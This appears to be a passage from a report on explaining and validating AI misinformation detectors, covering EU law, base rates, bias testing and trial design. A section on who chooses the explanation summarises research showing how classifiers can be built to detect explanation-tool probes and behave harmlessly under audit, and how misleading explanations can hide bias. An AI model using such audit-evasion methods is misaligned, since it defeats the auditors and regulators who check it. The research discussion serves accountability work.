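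The interviewees disagreed about faithfulness. Three wanted explanations that were easy to understand and pass on to readers, even if they didn't reflect a tool's inner workings. Another worried that a tool's account of its methodology might be made up. Designers who only provide the explanations that fact-checkers find most convenient may therefore produce unfaithful ones.

Interviewees were more relaxed about tools that suggest claims to check. Most had little interest in how these tools work, because a poor suggestion does them little harm. A Nigerian journalist had noticed that one tool tended to flag superlatives and figures, and took this into account when judging its suggestions. Warren and colleagues think word-importance scores would be easy to add to these tools. LIME and SHAP therefore seem best suited to ranking claims, where a fact-checker still investigates the claim and is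 responsible for the verdict.

Seven interviewees also wanted to know where a tool came from, and especially what data its developers had trained it on. Some had found that tools trained mainly on Western material failed on African accents or languages other than English, a problem they would not have foreseen from word scores.

The sample is small, and the researchers held all the interviews in English. However, no new themes came up after the eighth interview, and published principles for newsrooms support a similar view. Under the *Paris Charter on AI and Journalism* (2023), an initiative of Reporters Without Borders, media outlets are accountable for everything they publish, including when they use AI, and AI systems should be independently evaluated before newsrooms use them. An editor who relied on the detector by Patel and colleagues would remain responsible for its mistakes, and their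 paper includes only tests they ran themselves.

### What European law requires

European Union law creates several duties to explain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made an important ruling on one of them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, Case C-203/22). A phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The company explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

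On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that automates credit assessments must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The person assessed must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm alone is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

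The words "actually applied" appear to rule out post-hoc explanations that are convincing but give reasons the system did not use, so a company that relied on LIME or SHAP would need evidence that the scores were faithful. The Court's suggestion about different data is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a list of word scores. The press release doesn't settle whether an approximation of a model can count as a description of the procedure.

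It is also uncertain whether the person who wrote the report about the pill could use this right. The right covers decisions that software makes entirely on its own, using personal data, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing readers for one post might be significant for a freelance journalist who depends on them, but perhaps not for someone who posts as a hobby.

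The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers demotion explicitly. Prighter's *Statement of reasons* reproduces Article 17, under which a hosting provider must send the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it demotes content as illegal or contrary to its terms. The provider must have the user's contact details, and there is an exception for deceptive commercial content in high volumes. The table compares what the statement must contain with what the highlighted words provide:

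| Required in the statement of reasons | What "linked" and "warn" provide |
|---|---|
| The type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory | Nothing |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | Part of the reason for the classifier's score |
| Whether software detected the content or took the decision | Nothing |
| The law or contract term at issue, and why the content breaches it | Nothing |
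| How to complain or appeal, including to a court where applicable | Nothing |

Article 17 also requires the statement to be precise enough for the user to use these appeals effectively. If the platform's terms ban false health claims, the user needs to know which claim the platform considers false. The platform must disclose that it used automation, but the article does not require it to explain how the classifier works. The platform could therefore comply fully without LIME or SHAP, and running both on every post would not ensure compliance.

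The article lists restrictions on visibility, payments, accounts and access to the service, so it does not seem to cover a warning label that leaves a post's visibility unchanged or a low place in a fact-checker's queue.

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation. Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, a person can ask the organisation that used an AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, this right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one.

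Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces, includes systems that triage emergency patients and systems that help police evaluate evidence, but not systems that detect misinformation or assess news or health claims for the public. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. Only a further legal act by the Commission can change it.

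The closest entry is point 8(b), which covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a non-profit network, explains in *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) that the draft guidelines require such influence to be the system's specific purpose. They exclude general recommender systems, even though these can affect political opinions. EPD has asked the Commission to clarify that point 8(b) covers moderation systems tuned to amplify or suppress electoral content. A detector that a platform deliberately used to sway a referendum might therefore be high-risk, but one that looks for false claims about medicines would not. Patel and colleagues' description of their applications as "high-stakes" doesn't make them high-risk in law.

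The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the new date is 2 August 2028.

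The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept Article 86's original start date of 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation therefore already applies, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. This uncertainty makes no difference to the person who wrote the report about the pill, because the detector isn't listed in Annex III.

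### Who chooses the explanation

The organisation that makes a decision usually also explains it, and it has an interest in making the decision look reasonable. It can do this without reporting any false numbers. A platform that uses LIME has to choose a bandwidth, how many words to display, and whether to hide words such as "and". It could also switch to SHAP. These choices can change which words look important, so the platform could try several combinations and publish the explanation that makes its decision look most reasonable.

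Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied explanations designed to deceive. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then had software search for simple rules that closely matched its outputs. The rules could not include race or gender, and the software favoured features that experts would expect, such as earlier time in jail. This can work because features are often correlated, so permitted features can stand in for the excluded ones. They proved that an explanation can match a classifier on every case and still mislead people in this way.

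In a test, specialists in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust a classifier when they saw misleading rules explaining its decisions than when they saw how it really worked.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest developer can also manipulate the explanations these two tools produce. The altered inputs that explanation tools create often look different from real ones, so a developer can build a system that recognises them and responds harmlessly while discriminating in real cases. In experiments with tabular data on crime and credit, explanations of such systems often pointed to harmless features instead of race or gender.

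These experiments did not involve text, and they are not evidence that any platform deceives its users in this way. However, headlines with missing words would probably be at least as easy to recognise as altered table rows. Accountability also can't depend on the actor's honesty, because it has to work when the actor has something to hide.

Outside checks are difficult if the auditor sees only the verdicts and explanations the provider supplies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found that an auditor may need an impractically large number of explanations to check whether they are consistent, particularly when inputs have many features, as texts do. Because the explanations are local, few may cover the same inputs, so the auditor has few chances to find a contradiction.

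An auditor with direct access to the classifier could run it on real headlines, replace words with natural alternatives and compare error rates between communities. Such an auditor would have little need for the provider's explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), arguing that when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests, post-hoc explanations are too ambiguous to achieve the transparency the law aims for, and that other mechanisms are often better.

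The Austrian credit case offers two examples of such mechanisms. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman should receive a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company's explanation was accurate. The Court of Justice's ruling doesn't include this proposal, but it requires companies that refuse to disclose information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data to give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This brings in a forum that doesn't have to rely on the company's description of the information.

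### Institutional explanations

The strongest defence of explanations is that they can support accountability when institutions disclose more than word scores. Theunissen and Browning make a similar case for medicine in *Putting Explainable AI in Context* (2022), arguing that doctors need an "institutional explanation" that gives them reasons to rely on a system in their own practice. It covers the assumptions behind the design, how the system should work in the field, how its developers measured accuracy and how auditors look for failures. They argue that without this background, neither post-hoc explanations nor accuracy figures mean much to a doctor.

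The same idea would help the person who wrote the report about the pill. Suppose the platform disclosed that its health team had set the threshold at 0.80, that 12 of the 100 demoted drug-safety posts in its last audit were true, and that a named editor could reverse a decision. The writer would know whom to approach and could argue that demoting the report was a known type of mistake. The highlighted words would also become more useful, because if "linked" and "warn" appeared in most of the explanations for those 12 posts, the writer could ask the platform to test whether the classifier penalises words common in drug warnings.

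Institutions matter even for systems that are open to inspection. Leonelli proposes replacing post-hoc explanation with a Bayesian network, a model whose variables and assumptions experts specify in advance. The proposal still relies on people to authorise changes to the network, hear appeals and review past decisions.

A platform could also present its institutional explanation flatteringly, for example by auditing only the subjects on which its classifier does well. But outsiders can check such a disclosure more easily than word scores. An auditor with the platform's records can recount the true posts among the 100 and see whether there are 12. A list of highlighted words can't be checked in a comparable way, because LIME and SHAP can produce different lists for the same post without either being wrong.

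## What evidence would justify deployment

If a platform lets outsiders check its classifier's error counts for themselves, they get evidence about the classifier that doesn't depend on any explanation. Some philosophers argue that enough evidence of this kind can justify using a system nobody understands. If they are right, a misinformation detector needs better tests more than better explanations, and the hard part is deciding which tests are enough.

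### Reliability without explanation

The best-known version of this argument comes from medicine and was made by the ethicist Alex John London in 2019, as Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard recount in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023). London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that they still use lithium although nobody is sure why it stabilises mood. He concluded that it is "simply a lethal prejudice" to have a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models without assurance of some benefit to offset their errors.

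Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a similar position, called computational reliabilism, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* On this view, doctors are justified in believing a system's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence for this can include checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, the system's record in use, and expert judgement.

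Durán and Jongsma also think that explanation tools only move the problem of justification from the classifier to the tool, because a program that explains a black box is itself opaque. This objection doesn't rule out every explanation, since researchers can test the tools, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with LIME. But then the case for explanations also depends on tests.

Even a reliable result doesn't determine what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of software that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both can defend their decision. Similarly, a platform that knew a post was probably false would still have to decide whether to label it, demote it or leave it alone.

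In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) object that a system may be reliable in one place and time but not in another. They imagine a cancer algorithm that has learned to expect severe disease in an area with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm now overestimates the severity of cancer there, and some patients have surgery they don't need. Such overtreatment is hard to spot, and Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials could reveal it.

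They add that aspirin works the same way over time, whereas many algorithms change. The comparison is even weaker for misinformation, because people who spread rumours can reword them to get past a detector. Antibiotics are a closer parallel, since bacteria become resistant and doctors have to keep checking that a drug still works.

Averages can also hide who is harmed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) makes the related point that people can reach different verdicts about reliability depending on the level at which they assess it. A detector might make fewer mistakes than a newsroom's staff across all posts but more on posts about drug safety. If the newsroom always deferred to the detector because it was more reliable overall, it would make more mistakes about drug safety than if it had relied on its staff.

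Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard object that accuracy alone doesn't improve patients' health, because doctors may ignore an accurate system they don't understand. This is a reason to study software together with the people who use it. It gives little support to LIME and SHAP, because in the same article they consider post-hoc explanations incomplete and note that explaining a judgement is different from justifying it.

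These objections don't make explanation a requirement, but they show that good average performance on old data is not enough to justify deployment. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which is sympathetic to the reliability view, treats how to evaluate an opaque method in a given setting as a separate question.

### A case for one claim and one use

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that an institution wanting to act on an AI system's output prepare a "Validity Case", which states the claim behind the decision and the evidence for it. The evidence has to show that the output means what the institution says it means (construct validity), that the study supports the conclusion in the setting studied (internal validity), and that the conclusion also holds for the intended people, period and setting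 (external validity).

Mukundan and colleagues' main example is an employer whose model predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. If managers take a low score as a sign of poor diligence and reject the applicant, they have added two claims that accurate predictions don't support. People using a misinformation detector can easily make the same mistake. The score measures how closely a post resembles posts labelled fake. Saying that the post is false adds one claim, and saying that fewer people should see it adds another. Mukundan and colleagues wrote about claims about people, but their approach also works for posts.

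They describe four possible findings, each with its own consequence. The examples in the last column apply them to a detector:

| Finding | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "Fake" covers satire, opinion and false claims alike |
| The claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak | Get more evidence, narrow the use or hold back | The developer tested only claims from the pandemic |
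| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, with monitoring | Ranking English-language health claims for fact-checkers |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions | The detector regularly flags true drug warnings |

Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to fix their standards before testing where feasible, taking into account how serious and reversible the errors are. They don't set a universal accuracy threshold. Under their proposal, the developer supplies evidence of what the system can do, and the organisation deploying it has to show that it works locally. A newsroom therefore couldn't rely only on the results from Patel and colleagues. The proposal is untested, and Mukundan and colleagues warn that a completed template provides no assurance.

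A newsroom might claim, "Over the next six months, ranking English-language health posts by this score will help our fact-checkers find at least 20% more harmful false claims per shift than our current queue." The claim is specific about the use, the posts, the period and the alternative, and the newsroom could find out if it is wrong. The alternative should be whatever the newsroom would otherwise do, such as following up readers' reports or searching for phrases like "miracle cure". Patel and colleagues compare their detector with other models but not with existing practice in any of the three fields they name.

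### From a balanced test set to a real stream

A detector's test scores can look very different once the share of false posts changes. On the combined dataset, the DistilBERT detector that Patel and colleagues built has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87, and they describe the classes as balanced. Suppose, then, that the test set contains 1,000 fake and 1,000 real items. The detector catches 870 of the fakes. If these make up 89% of its flags, it must also have flagged about 108 real items. In general, for equal classes:

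$$\text{false positive rate} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} = 0.87 \times \frac{0.11}{0.89} \approx 10.8\%$$

On a real platform, most posts are not false. The share that is false is called the base rate. If it is 2%, then 2,000 of every 100,000 posts are false and 98,000 are not. The detector catches 1,740 of the false posts and wrongly flags about 10,500 of the others, so only about 14% of its flags are right. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates:

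| Share of posts that are false | False posts caught | Other posts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43,500 | 5,400 | 89% |
| 10% | 8,700 | 9,700 | 47% |
| 2% | 1,740 | 10,500 | 14% |
| 0.5% | 435 | 10,700 | 4% |

The detector's recall and false positive rate are the same in every row, and only the stream of posts changes. The 2% is an assumption, and a platform would have to measure the share of false posts in its own stream, but any platform where false posts are rare will have this problem.

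Whether 14% precision is acceptable depends on the use. A fact-checker who picked 100 posts at random from this stream would find two false ones on average, while 100 flagged posts would contain about 14. The detector could therefore help considerably in ranking posts to check, if the newsroom's present method does worse. If a platform used the same detector to apply warning labels, it would label about six posts wrongly for every one it labeled correctly.

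A low share of correct flags can also make explanations harmful. If people responded to these flags as the volunteers did in the earlier headline-sorting example, explanations would lower their accuracy on flagged posts from 46% to 30%.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more false posts. Suppose a platform accepts catching only half of the false posts but wants 90% of its flags to be right. It would catch 1,000 false posts and could wrongly flag about 111 of the 98,000 real posts, a false positive rate of 0.11%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, a developer would need to test about 2,600 real posts without a mistake. If half of the 4,541 test items in the Patel study are real, the study has too few real items to establish this, even with a perfect result.

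### New sources, uneven errors and new wording

These calculations assume that the detector performs as well on new posts as it did in testing, which is optimistic when the training and test items come from the same datasets. Developers should train on older posts and test on later ones, keep some outlets and topics out of training, and make sure that copies of one rumour don't appear in both the training and test sets.

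*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) provides a benchmark for tests of this kind, covering six sorts of change: time, events, topics, publishers, political bias and type of misinformation. The baseline model had particular difficulty with unfamiliar classes of publisher. It also did worse on publishers that appeared less often in the data, and it did not treat all political biases the same way. Year-to-year changes within a publisher's articles mattered less than expected.

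The last result is encouraging but may not apply to individual claims. The benchmark labels each article by its publisher's reliability, and a publisher's style may hardly change in a year, whereas the truth of a rumour about a new drug can become clear within a week. A platform that judges single posts would therefore still need to test its classifier on later claims that fact-checkers have investigated individually.

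Verhoeven and colleagues also list GossipCop, one of the two datasets in the Patel study, among datasets whose creators verify articles in one class individually and take articles in the other class from publishers associated with that class. A detector can then score well by recognising publishers. Removing whole publishers from the training data would show how much of the 85.8% accuracy depends on recognising them.

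Developers also need to report errors separately for topics, languages, dialects and outlets. Neumann and colleagues cite research on hate speech detectors that wrongly labelled a disproportionate share of tweets in African American English as toxic. An overall error rate can hide a similar disparity in a misinformation detector. In the example with 98,000 posts that are not false, suppose that 3,000 are about drug safety and the detector wrongly flags 1,200 of them, or 40%. The rate for the other posts would be 9.8%, and the overall rate would still be 10.8%.

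The test set needs enough posts from small groups to estimate their error rates precisely. If a detector wrongly flags ten of 100 true posts from one community, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Patel and colleagues report separate accuracies for health claims and celebrity stories, but the health figure is for DistilBERT and the celebrity figure is for RoBERTa, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the subject and how much from the model.

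Neumann and colleagues identify another group that an average can hide: people who supply evidence, such as users who report a post or fact-checkers who investigate it. A system can treat them unjustly by giving their reports too little credibility. If a platform ignores reports from speakers of one language, its records will lack rumours in that language, and the detector's measured recall for that language may be higher than its true recall.

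Tests of wording should show whether the detector responds to a claim or to its style. A developer could take 500 true and 500 false claims that fact-checkers have settled and write a sober and a sensational version of each. Both versions must make the same claim, so if the detector's verdicts differ, one of them is wrong. For the report about the blood pressure pill, the sober version might begin "Regulator confirms fainting risk" and the sensational one "Doctors' shocking warning about common pill".

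The developer should repeat the test with versions written by current language models, because anyone can now use one to turn a rumour into fluent news prose. A more accurate or larger detector may not be harder to fool. Verhoeven and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Przybyła and colleagues in which larger language models were more vulnerable to small changes in the text, and work in which training on altered examples made detectors more robust.

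### Testing explanations with the people who use them

A newsroom that doesn't plan to show or use explanations doesn't need to test them. If it does plan to, tests should at least show that removing the words with the highest LIME scores changes the classifier's output more than removing random words of similar length and frequency. Developers should report the result for wrong verdicts as well as right ones, because fact-checkers most need help when the classifier is wrong.

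High accuracy does not show that a model's explanations are reliable. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) audited LIME and SHAP on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. One model had an AUROC above 0.99, yet for some cases SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. The dataset had only 253 records, so the result is a reason for caution but not strong evidence.

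The audit also shows how a summary score can mislead. Ralinirina and colleagues combine stability and fidelity into a single "Trust Score", and they take high fidelity to mean that removing the top features shifts the prediction. But their formula gives higher values when the prediction changes less. A comparison with randomly chosen features would have made such a problem easier to notice.

The next step is a trial with the people who would use the detector, because a test of the software alone can miss problems that arise when people use it. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. Participants who used language models identified relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well on their own.

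A trial for a newsroom should randomly assign fact-checkers to four groups: no AI, the detector's verdicts alone, verdicts with explanations, and verdicts with placebo explanations. For the placebo, software could highlight the same number of words in the same colours, choosing words that sound relevant without consulting the classifier. Three comparisons then answer different questions:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
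|---|---|
| Verdicts alone and no AI | Whether the detector helps or harms |
| Explanations and verdicts alone | Whether adding highlighted words changes people's judgements |
| Explanations and placebo | Whether it matters which words the software highlights |

If participants did equally well with the placebo, the newsroom would have no reason to prefer the words LIME highlights. Participants should judge claims that other fact-checkers have already settled, and the researchers should tell them about the placebo afterwards.

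A trial must have the same mix of right and wrong verdicts as the intended use. If 14% of the flags in a live queue are right, a trial in which 75% are right could make a harmful explanation look helpful. Researchers should report separately how often people accept right verdicts and how often they accept wrong ones, along with accuracy and the time spent on each claim. They should also record how serious the mistakes are, because missing one false claim about insulin may matter more than making ten errors about celebrities.

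Such a trial needs more journalists than earlier studies had. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance of wrong verdicts from 35% to 45%. A standard rule of thumb gives about 384 judgements of wrong verdicts per group, if all the judgements are independent. But judgements by the same person tend to be alike. If a tenth of the variation comes from differences between people, and each person judges 20 wrong verdicts, each group needs about 1,114 judgements, or 56 people. Four groups would need 224 journalists, compared with the 27 in the study by Schmitt and colleagues. Several newsrooms would probably have to run the trial together.

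Mukundan and colleagues stress that even a successful trial supports deployment only with the same software, people and working conditions. If fact-checkers had ten minutes and a search engine for each claim, we could infer little from their results about readers who see a label while scrolling.

### Silent running, staged release and a stopping rule

Before anyone acts on the detector's scores, the organisation should run it silently on live posts, with the scores hidden from everyone. Fact-checkers then examine a random sample of the posts without knowing their scores. This shows the real base rate and the share of flags that are right, and lets a newsroom compare the detector's ranking with its existing queue.

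False posts that the detector misses are hard to count. In the stream with a 2% base rate, the detector leaves about 87,700 posts unflagged, and only 260 of them are false. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would contain about three false ones, which is too few for a good estimate of recall. Fact-checkers can get a better estimate from the same amount of work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold and correcting for the uneven sampling, though they still need to include some posts with very low scores.

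Fact-checkers will also come across posts that are neither true nor false. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that speculation and opinion make up a sizeable part of what people publish online, but most misinformation datasets leave them out or don't discuss them. Two fact-checkers should therefore judge each sampled post independently, with "cannot be verified" as an option, and the organisation should publish how often they disagree.

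A silent run can't show how people respond to the detector, so release should begin on a small scale. A newsroom might use the ranking at one desk on randomly chosen days and compare the results with those from the other days. The queue should always include some posts picked at random. Otherwise, fact-checkers will mostly investigate posts that the detector scores highly, and if developers retrain it on those results, it may never learn about the rumours it misses.

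Monitoring has to continue after the full release. Mukundan and colleagues want organisations to track when staff overrule a system, what happens on review and whether failures concentrate in particular groups. They also want them to name who can suspend the system and to list in advance the changes that require new validation, such as a new model or workflow. For a detector, that list should also include a new language or a major news event such as an epidemic.

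Appeals reveal some mistakes but are a poor measure of how many there are. The author of a demoted post may not think an appeal is worth the trouble, and readers can't complain about a report they never saw. Random checks of the classifier's decisions are therefore necessary even if few people appeal.

A stopping rule specifies which results from those checks would suspend the detector's use. Suppose a platform accepts that up to 5% of demoted posts may be true and has fact-checkers examine 200 randomly chosen demotions each week. It could suspend demotion whenever they find 17 or more true posts. If exactly 5% of demoted posts were true, this would trigger a suspension by chance in roughly one week in 40. If the share rose to 12%, it would trigger one in about 19 weeks out of 20. The platform might also suspend demotion after a single very serious mistake, such as hiding an official warning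 about a dangerous drug.

The platform should set these numbers before release, when it has no decision to defend. When it suspends the detector, it should restore both the demoted posts in the sample and similar posts that the detector demoted in earlier weeks.

### What journalism can borrow from medicine

Clinical AI has established practices for several of these steps. CONSORT-AI, a set of reporting guidelines published in 2020, covers trials of treatments that involve an AI system. According to Mukundan and colleagues, the guidelines require researchers to report the system's version, how it fitted into clinical work, how people interacted with it and what errors it made. A trial report on a misinformation detector could cover the same items, with the newsroom or platform in place of the clinic.

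Regulators also approve medical software for a defined task. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, after a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The authorisation covered a particular use in adults with diabetes, whereas Patel and colleagues recommend their detector for three whole fields.

Mukundan and colleagues use the detection of diabetic eye disease as an example of a claim that evidence can support well. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs in the retina, and researchers can compare the software's results with eye specialists' diagnoses. Misinformation has no comparable definition. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, experts disagree about how much content, medium and intent matter, and datasets differ on whether to include satire and propaganda. A detector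 that is accurate by one organisation's standard can therefore be inaccurate by another's.

Journalism also lacks a counterpart to the FDA and a widely adopted reporting standard like CONSORT-AI. Many journalists would object to a government body that licensed their tools. The Paris Charter calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify which tests are enough. Groups of newsrooms could fill part of this gap by agreeing on a test protocol, paying outside researchers to apply it and publishing the failures. A health agency or hospital that wants to label misinformation could adopt clinical trial practices directly.

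Measuring benefit is harder for journalism and health communication than for many treatments. A drug trial can count strokes or deaths, but a trial of warning labels may have to measure what people believe or share, which may not reflect what they do about their health. A patient could correctly identify a false post about insulin in a survey and still try the herbal tea it promotes. Organisations should therefore not present better answers in an experiment as proof of better health.

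### How much evidence each use needs

The burden of proof should rise as the software does more without human review and as its mistakes become harder to reverse. The table sets out the evidence for ranking, labels and demotion, and how much of it Patel and colleagues provide:

| Step | Ranking | Warning labels | Automatic demotion | Completed by Patel and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the use and the alternative | Compare with the present queue | Compare with no label and with labels from fact-checkers | Compare with demotion after human review | No, only fields of use and other models |
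| Test on later posts and unseen sources | Yes | Yes, including major new events | Yes, repeated regularly | No |
| Report errors by topic, language and outlet | Mainly missed claims | Missed claims and false alarms | Both, with a limit for each group | In part, by dataset but with different models |
| Test rewording and AI-written text | Yes | Yes | Yes, including deliberate evasion | No, planned in part |
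| Test explanations against random and placebo highlights | If fact-checkers see them | If readers see them | If appeals staff or authors see them | No |
| Run a user trial | With fact-checkers | With ordinary readers | With appeals staff, plus a trial of demotion itself | No |
| Run silently | Weeks | Months | Months, with a large sample of flagged posts | No, but they plan a speed test on streaming data |
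| Release in stages, with a stopping rule | At one desk | To a small share of readers | To a small share of posts, with appeals | No |

A newsroom that uses a detector to rank rumours might reasonably accept one whose flags are mostly wrong. Filling some places in the queue at random and continuing to consider readers' reports reduce the risk that a serious rumour never reaches the top. The newsroom's own staff could complete the silent run, and if the detector doesn't improve on the present queue, the newsroom can stop using it with little harm.

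Warning labels need much stronger evidence because their mistakes are public and can be numerous. Neumann and colleagues report that Facebook labelled 180 million messages as potentially misleading during the 2020 US election season. If 1% of those labels were wrong, 1.8 million messages would have been mislabelled. A platform would also have to show that readers don't take a missing label as a sign that a post is true.

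Automatic demotion needs the most evidence. A trial of readers' judgements can't justify it, because the software demotes posts before readers can judge them. The platform could choose a random share of the posts that score above its threshold, leave them at full reach and have fact-checkers examine them quickly. Comparing these posts with the demoted ones would show how much demotion reduces the audience for false claims and how much true reporting it hides. Posts that could cause immediate physical harm would need separate treatment, since leaving them at full reach for an experiment would be hard to defend.

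If human review before demotion achieves nearly the same reduction, the platform has little reason to automate the decision. Speed is the best argument for automation, because a false post can spread widely before anyone checks it. A platform could test that argument by measuring how many people see a false post before human review is finished. It might then use a short automatic delay, followed by review, for posts that are spreading fast. If the platform wrongly delayed the report about the blood pressure pill, the author would lose an hour or two of readers rather than most of them.
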